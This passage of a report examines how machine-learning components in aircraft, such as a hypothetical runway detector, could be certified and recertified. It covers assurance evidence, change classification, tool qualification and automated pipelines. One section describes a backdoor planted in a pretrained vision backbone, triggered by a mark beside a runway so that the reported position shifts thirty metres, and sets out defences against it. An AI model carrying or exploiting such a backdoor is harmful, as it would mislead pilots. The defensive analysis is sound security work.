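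She also argues that military aviation can't simply copy civil rules, because its aircraft have different missions and face different threats. Her case study is a camera system that helps to guide a refuelling boom to another aircraft in flight, which is fairly similar to the runway detector. A civil analyst can assume that few people have a reason to attack a particular landing aid, but a military system may face a hostile state that could spend years placing a backdoor and then display the trigger in combat. Switching to another instrument may also be harder if the enemy is jamming it.

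### A tampered backbone on both tracks

Suppose an intruder plants a backdoor in the backbone at the laboratory that trained it. The hypothetical company doesn't need to know this on the safety track, because it has to deal with unintended behaviour of the detector whatever the cause. It assesses the severity of the possible failure, a wrong runway position that looks right to the pilot, and assigns level C because of the comparison with radio guidance. It then carries out the six steps of learning assurance, which may or may not expose the backdoor.

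The security track starts from the attacker:

1. **Define the threat.** Somebody alters the backbone before the company downloads it, then places a mark beside a runway.
2. **Trace it to a failure.** The altered weights survive fine-tuning and conversion, and the detector reports a position thirty metres to the left.
3. **Rate it.** The effect is major, as on the safety track. The attack is difficult, because the intruder has to break into a laboratory, predict how the company will use the backbone and get near a runway. But one altered backbone could affect every aircraft with the detector.
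4. **Choose protections.** The company verifies the laboratory's signature, searches the backbone for triggers, tests images with suspicious marks, and compares the detector with the radio guidance.
5. **Show that they work.** Engineers plant backdoors of their own in copies of the backbone, and see whether the checks find them and whether the comparison blanks the display in time.

The fifth step gives the company a measured detection rate, though only for the kinds of backdoor its engineers thought to plant.

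Much of the evidence from the development pipeline could serve both tracks. No authority has published a list of what it would accept for a component like this, so the following is only what each track could reasonably use:

| Evidence | Safety track | Security track |
|---|---|---|
| AI-BOM and lineage graph | Identify the exact data and models behind the approved version | Show which outside suppliers to analyse |
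| Signature on the backbone | Confirms that the company used the intended file | Shows that nobody altered the file after signing |
| Laboratory's training record | Documents data and methods the company didn't control | Makes tampering harder, unless the intruder controlled the training cluster |
| Inspection of photographs and labels | Shows that the data meet the quality requirements | May reveal poisoning |
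| Trigger search and tests with suspicious marks | Look for unintended behaviour | Test for known types of backdoor |
| Matching hashes from a second export and compilation | Show that the conversion is repeatable | Show that nobody tampered with one of the two machines |
| Comparison of trained model and flight code | Shows that the conversion preserved accuracy | May reveal tampering during conversion |
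| Tests of the comparison with radio guidance | Support the choice of level C | Show that the protection works without knowledge of the trigger |

The company can arrange this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the detector is safe enough for its stated use. The top claim would be that a wrong position from the detector won't mislead the pilot into a dangerous landing. Three narrower claims would support it: the trained model meets its requirements in the stated conditions, the flight code gives nearly the same answers as the model, and the comparison catches dangerous errors that remain.

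The company could support the first claim by arguing that nobody tampered with the backbone, but its evidence for this is weak because it can't inspect the laboratory. The third claim is stronger because it doesn't depend on the laboratory. The radio guidance doesn't use the backbone, and engineers can trace every line of the comparison program under DO-178C.

The comparison might not catch an attacker who also interfered with the radio signal, because both positions could then be wrong in the same direction. An attacker with only the backdoor could still blank the display on every approach to a marked runway, so the company has to show that losing the detector at a bad moment is safe. The company also can't use the same argument to sell the detector later for runways without radio guidance.

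The company could avoid the problem by training the detector from scratch. It would then know where all the data came from, and Part-IS would cover the whole training process. But it would need many more photographs, and a detector trained on too few could miss more runways in ordinary use than one built on a backbone that is probably sound.

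## Recertifying a system after a change

A team that follows DevSecOps may release a new version every day, but an aircraft's type certificate covers one fixed design that an authority approved, and every aircraft of that type has to match it. If the hypothetical company installed a new runway detector without approval, the aircraft would no longer conform to its certificate, even if the new detector was safer.

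Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, propose adding DevOps to the W-shaped process for learned components, so that the model keeps improving from experience in service. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) points out two obstacles: certification traditionally starts from fixed requirements, and aircraft hardware can't change as often as software.

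A company can release daily to its own test machines and submit only a few versions for approval, which slightly reduces the conflict between frequent releases and certification. But it still has to repeat much of the verification for each version it submits, and an urgent security fix can't wait for the next submission.

### How authorities handle a change

A company that wants to change an approved design classifies the change, works out what it affects, repeats the affected verification and obtains approval. EASA recognises two classes. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that matters for airworthiness. Every other change is major. The FAA divides changes in the same way. (A "major" change is not the same thing as a "major" failure effect, which is the severity that leads to level C.)

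EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* includes guidance on software whose failure could have a major, hazardous or catastrophic effect. A change to such software is major if it does any of the following:

- alters the executable code of level A or B software, unless it only varies a parameter within a range that the company has already verified
- moves software into or out of level A, B or C
- deeply changes level C code, for example by re-engineering it for a new processor

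Any change is also major if it alters the aircraft's operating limits, needs a considerable amount of new evidence, or relies on a method of showing compliance that EASA hasn't accepted for that kind of change.

This guidance doesn't mention learned weights. A company might argue that retraining only varies parameters, but that argument seems weak, because nobody has verified a safe range for each of several million weights. It is also unclear whether new weights count as a deep change to level C software. EASA asks companies to consult it when they are in doubt.

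The next step is a change impact analysis. The US aerospace trade body AIA describes the usual approach in its *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected areas Recommendations Report* (2022). Engineers list what they changed directly, then the areas they didn't change but may have affected. If the hypothetical company replaced its exporter, the quantised model would change directly. The affected areas might include the flight code's speed and how often its answers disagree with the radio guidance.

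The company then lists the certification requirements it must demonstrate again, and says whether it will do so by test, calculation or analysis. EASA approves major changes itself, but an approved design organisation can approve its own minor changes and keep the evidence on file for inspectors. UK CAA's *AMC 21.A.95 Requirements for the approval of a minor change* sets out the same arrangement for minor changes in Britain. Classification therefore greatly affects how long approval takes, which gives the company a reason to prefer "minor" when it makes the first classification.

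Security analysis didn't fit this process well. In 2022, AIA found that what a company had to submit under the guidance in DO-326A depended on how dangerous an attack on the system could be, not on what the company had changed. A small change to an important system could therefore require far more analysis than it warranted. EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) replaced the European version of that standard and revised its section on change impact.

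### Tool qualification

Programs can repeat verification faster than people can, but somebody has to decide whether to trust the programs. The rule that tools must be qualified if nobody checks their output applies here too. According to Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing this kind of software, companies must follow DO-330, a companion standard to DO-178C.

The effort depends on the software's level and, as the compiler company AdaCore notes, on what a mistake by the tool could do to the software. There are five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

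| Possible mistake | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool puts an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| The tool misses an error, and the company uses its result to justify reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| The tool misses an error, but the company does all the other work anyway | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

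For the level C runway detector, an exporter would need TQL-3 if nobody checked its output. The company could instead compare the exported model's outputs with the original's. The comparison program might then need qualification, but only to TQL-5, because it could miss an error but not introduce one. A program that decided which tests to skip after a change would fall in the second row, so automating recertification adds new tools to qualify.

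Qualification covers a particular version of a tool in a particular use, which makes automatic updates awkward. Similarly, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* says that companies still using processes accepted for the edition before DO-178C must show by analysis that they haven't significantly changed those processes or their development environment. FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) also requires that the processes have no known deficiencies.

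Qualification addresses a tool's own errors but offers little protection against tampering. If an intruder replaced a qualified exporter, the qualification report would still look fine, so the company also needs to verify the tool's hash before each use.

### Air Sight

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried to automate part of the certification of Air Sight, a level D system, in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*. Air Sight is an experimental program that uses YOLOv8, an image model from Ultralytics, to recognise military and civilian vehicles from a reconnaissance aircraft.

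The method takes in the dataset, the model, the project's documents and the results of tests. Programs check the data, the model's accuracy, its tolerance of blur and noise, and drift. People assess matters such as usability and how the parts work together. The output is a table of scores called an assurance profile, with a weighted total

S = Σ wⱼSⱼ

where Sⱼ is the score for one process and wⱼ its weight. For Air Sight, the result was:

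| Process | Score out of 100 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 | 23.5 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 | 31.5 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 | 9.2 |
| Total | | | 74.7 |

A total between 70 and 80 means "moderate assurance". Sridhar and colleagues chose the scale and weights themselves. They conclude that Air Sight meets the criteria for level D, but no aviation authority has approved the system or the method.

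The average hides serious weaknesses. Quality assurance scored below 60, which would be "insufficient" on the same scale. Change management, one part of configuration management, scored 58 because the project had no structured way to handle updates after certification. If that score had been zero, the total would have dropped by only 58 × 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 2.2 points, and Air Sight would still have had moderate assurance. DO-178C doesn't allow strong areas to offset weak ones, because a company has to meet every objective that applies at its software's level.

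After certification, Air Sight would undergo periodic drift checks. Four things would trigger recertification: accuracy below a set threshold, a change of more than 30 per cent in the data's distribution or the model's architecture, new operating conditions, and changes to how the system handles uncertain cases. It isn't clear what a 30 per cent change in architecture means. Swapping in a new backbone with the same architecture wouldn't trigger recertification under this rule, even if every weight were different.

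Sridhar and colleagues tested the approach by adding random noise to the validation images. The model still found 75 per cent of the objects, and 79 per cent of its detections were correct. They call the loss minimal but don't give the figures for clean images alongside them. Their robustness tests did not include deliberate attacks, and none of the profile's 14 items covers where components came from. The study shows that a team can produce such a profile, but not that a system with a high score is safe.

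### Assurance cases that a pipeline keeps up to date

An assurance case goes out of date when its claims depend on tests of a version that has since changed. A pipeline could find those claims automatically if it stored each piece of evidence with the hashes of everything the evidence depended on. Let D(e) be that list for a piece of evidence e. If somebody changes artifact u, the evidence to replace is

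{e : D(e) contains u or any member of Desc(u)}

where Desc(u) is the set of u's descendants, as in the component map. The pipeline would repeat those tests, attach the new results to the case and mark any claim that no longer had support. It couldn't detect a broken assumption that nobody had written down, such as the order of the colours in the camera's images.

In *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues describe a French open-source platform meant to produce some of this evidence. It takes a neural network, or data for training one, and descriptions of the operating conditions and the target processor. It outputs source code and documents that fill in an assurance-case template. The researchers want every operation, from splitting the dataset to compiling the code, to give exactly the same result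 when repeated. In 2024, this work was at an early stage and had no certification results.

A template can save time, but people may learn more from building the argument themselves. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) examined a system that identifies which lights are attached to an aircraft's computers. They worked through EASA's objectives and met the key ones. Separately, they argued for three broad properties: that the intended behaviour is right, that the system carries it out, and that nothing extra in the system does unacceptable harm. Building this argument uncovered several reasons to doubt the machine-learning method. Refilling last month's template in a pipeline would probably not have revealed them.

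### A framework for defence AI

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a process for the US Defense Department that also ends in an assurance case. They complain that separate offices review performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics, each with its own vocabulary. Security testers may attack a robot's software without feeding altered images to its model, while a safety board may check the robot's mechanics without considering such images. The robot can then pass both reviews even though an altered image would send it the wrong way.

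The process has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** From a military need and a proposed system, the developers write the claims they must support, the evidence each claim requires and a plan for getting it.
2. **Establish.** They test the system, fix problems and test again until the people responsible accept the assurance case.
3. **Maintain.** They monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when somebody identifies a new risk.

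Retraining a model counts as a modification, so somebody has to request it, review it and track which version is in use. Evidence from existing reviews can go into the same case, which should avoid repeated tests. Kapusta and colleagues don't set pass marks or prescribe test methods. They say the process needs more detail before programmes can apply it, and they report no trials, so its effect on speed is unknown.

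### Continuous authority to operate

The Defense Department already has a faster process for cybersecurity. Before a military system can run, a senior official must accept its remaining cyber risk by granting it an authority to operate. An authorisation has typically lasted up to three years, and a significant change could require a new review.

A department memo of February 2022 set conditions for continuous authorisation. The team must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and use an approved DevSecOps design with a secure software supply chain. The official therefore reviews live monitoring data and evidence about the team and its pipeline, and grants permission to keep releasing new versions without a fresh authorisation for each one. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had received an early form of this permission in 2018. Its case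 shows that frequent release can work for military software, but it provides little evidence about software that guides an aircraft, because Kessel Run's programs help people on the ground plan air operations.

The department has since tried to speed up the rest of its cyber approvals. Its 2025 Software Fast Track initiative aimed to make more use of bills of materials and outside assessments. In September 2025, the department announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace a process it considered too dependent on checklists and manual work. The new process has five phases, from design to operations, and emphasises automation, continuous monitoring and reuse of other offices' assessments.

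None of this establishes that an aircraft is safe to fly. US military aircraft have separate airworthiness criteria in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C, as *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* notes. A military version of the runway detector could have excellent network monitoring and a current authority to operate, and still report the wrong position for the runway in fog.

### Three changes to the runway detector

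Suppose an authority has approved the hypothetical detector as level C software on one aircraft type, with its comparison against radio guidance. No authority has published rules for the three changes below. Except for the points attributed to EASA, the answers are inferences from the general rules, and an authority could disagree with them.

**A security patch to a training library.** The training program uses a library to read suppliers' label files. Someone reports that a specially crafted label file can run commands on the training machine. The library isn't on the aircraft, so patching it changes neither the flight code's hash nor the approved design. The company can patch it immediately, and all its evidence for the installed detector remains valid.

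That holds only if nobody exploited the flaw before the patch. The company should search its old deliveries for malicious label files. If it finds one, the checkpoint and everything made from it become suspect. Before the next training run, it should also read every stored label file with both versions of the library and compare the results. If they match exactly, the patch hasn't changed the training data.

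**Retraining on extended data.** The company adds 5,000 photographs of snowy runways and fine-tunes again from the same backbone. Nearly every weight may change, so test results from the old checkpoint don't carry over. The company has to repeat the accuracy tests for all conditions, since training on snow could make the detector less accurate in fog. It also has to check that the new photographs don't show the same landings as the test images.

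Whether the change is major or minor depends partly on why the company wanted the photographs. If the detector's approval excluded snow and the company now wants to include it, the operating limits will be different, so the change is major under EASA's guidance. If the approval already covered snow and the company only wants fewer errors, it could argue that the change is minor.

Suppose the company replaces its backbone with one from another laboratory. The photographs and labels have not changed, so the earlier inspections of them still hold. The old laboratory's signature, its training record and the trigger search on the old backbone's weights are not evidence about the new file.

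If the new backbone has a different architecture, the flight code performs different calculations. This resembles EASA's example of re-engineered code, so the change is probably major. If the architecture is the same, the change looks like retraining to anyone comparing the code. It still deserves a much more thorough security review than retraining does, because the company now depends on an organisation it hasn't assessed.

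| Evidence | Library patch | Retraining | New backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on existing photographs and labels | Keep | Keep, and check the new ones | Keep |
| Backbone's signature, training record and trigger search | Keep | Keep | Repeat |
| Accuracy tests, including images with suspicious marks | Keep | Repeat | Repeat |
| Comparison of trained model and flight code | Keep | Repeat | Repeat |
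| Second export and compilation | Keep | Repeat | Repeat |
| Speed and memory use on the aircraft's processor | Keep | Keep after a short check | Repeat if the architecture differs |
| Tracing and tests of the program that compares positions | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Tests of the detector and that program together | Keep | Repeat | Repeat |

### The dispute over automated evidence

Supporters of automated evidence argue that slow approval is dangerous, because a company may leave a known fault on an aircraft to avoid the cost of recertifying a fix. Luettig and colleagues want certification to allow for AI that keeps changing, and think tools that track dataset and model versions could help with traceability. All six experts interviewed for *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* saw a need for continuous monitoring. An automated pipeline can repeat every test after each change, whereas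 people under time pressure might run only a few.

The main objection is that a pipeline rewards whatever it can measure. Air Sight's total would rise to 81.2, or "strong assurance", if its team perfected the development score and left audits and monitoring exactly as they were. Frequent automatic testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. If an unacceptable model has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 20 such models with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is

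1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Independent review could suffer too. DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to check 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, but only 5 of the 62 at level C. If one team writes the model, the tests, the pass marks and the program that assembles the assurance case, an outside reviewer may see only a list of passed checks. The experts in the interviews also insisted that people remain accountable and that AI can't certify itself.

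Automated evidence is most convincing when the question has an exact answer, such as whether two builds have the same hash. It is much weaker on whether the photographs represent the conditions pilots will meet, or whether a claim still follows from its evidence. The company could let the pipeline repeat the measurements, and a separate team could set the pass marks, keep some test images secret, and work through the arguments for a few claims by hand for each release.

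### When a patch can't wait for verification

Suppose researchers publish a flaw in the image library that runs on the aircraft. The flaw would let an attacker run commands on the detector's computer if they can reach it through its maintenance connection. The company has a patch, but repeating the safety verification will take six weeks, and attackers may start exploiting the flaw much sooner, as they did with LiteLLM's access-key flaw.

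EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18* describes how to assess such a risk. Analysts identify the possible routes of attack, work out the safety consequences, consider existing protections and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the company writes down why and can keep using the detector while it tests the patch. If it isn't, the company has to reduce the risk, either by patching or by other means.

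The company could disconnect the maintenance link, or turn off the detector until the patch is ready. Turning off the detector is practical because the approval covers only runways with radio guidance, where pilots can land without it. With the detector off, a failure of the patched software would endanger nobody during the six weeks.

The choice would be much harder if the detector were the only landing guidance in fog. The unpatched version could let in an attacker, while a hurried patch could introduce an error that affects every landing. Nobody can reliably estimate the first risk, so the choice can't be settled by calculation. One compromise would be to test the parts that the patch touches first, allow the new version only in clear weather, and finish the other tests before lifting that limit. This would need the authority's approval, which it could refuse.

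Under EASA's guidance, a change required by an airworthiness directive is normally major, but EASA can agree to treat a simple one as minor because the agency is already involved. Other security fixes may have to go through the slower process for major changes. The same guidance gives changes to a security control between a closed aircraft system and a more open one as an example of a major change, which could include tightening a firewall.

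The company will have far less to verify if it can fix a few lines in the approved version of the library than if it must move to the newest release. Recertification will also be easier if, before anyone found the flaw, the company agreed a short test plan for urgent patches with the authority and isolated the image library from the rest of the flight code so that a patch affects fewer tests.
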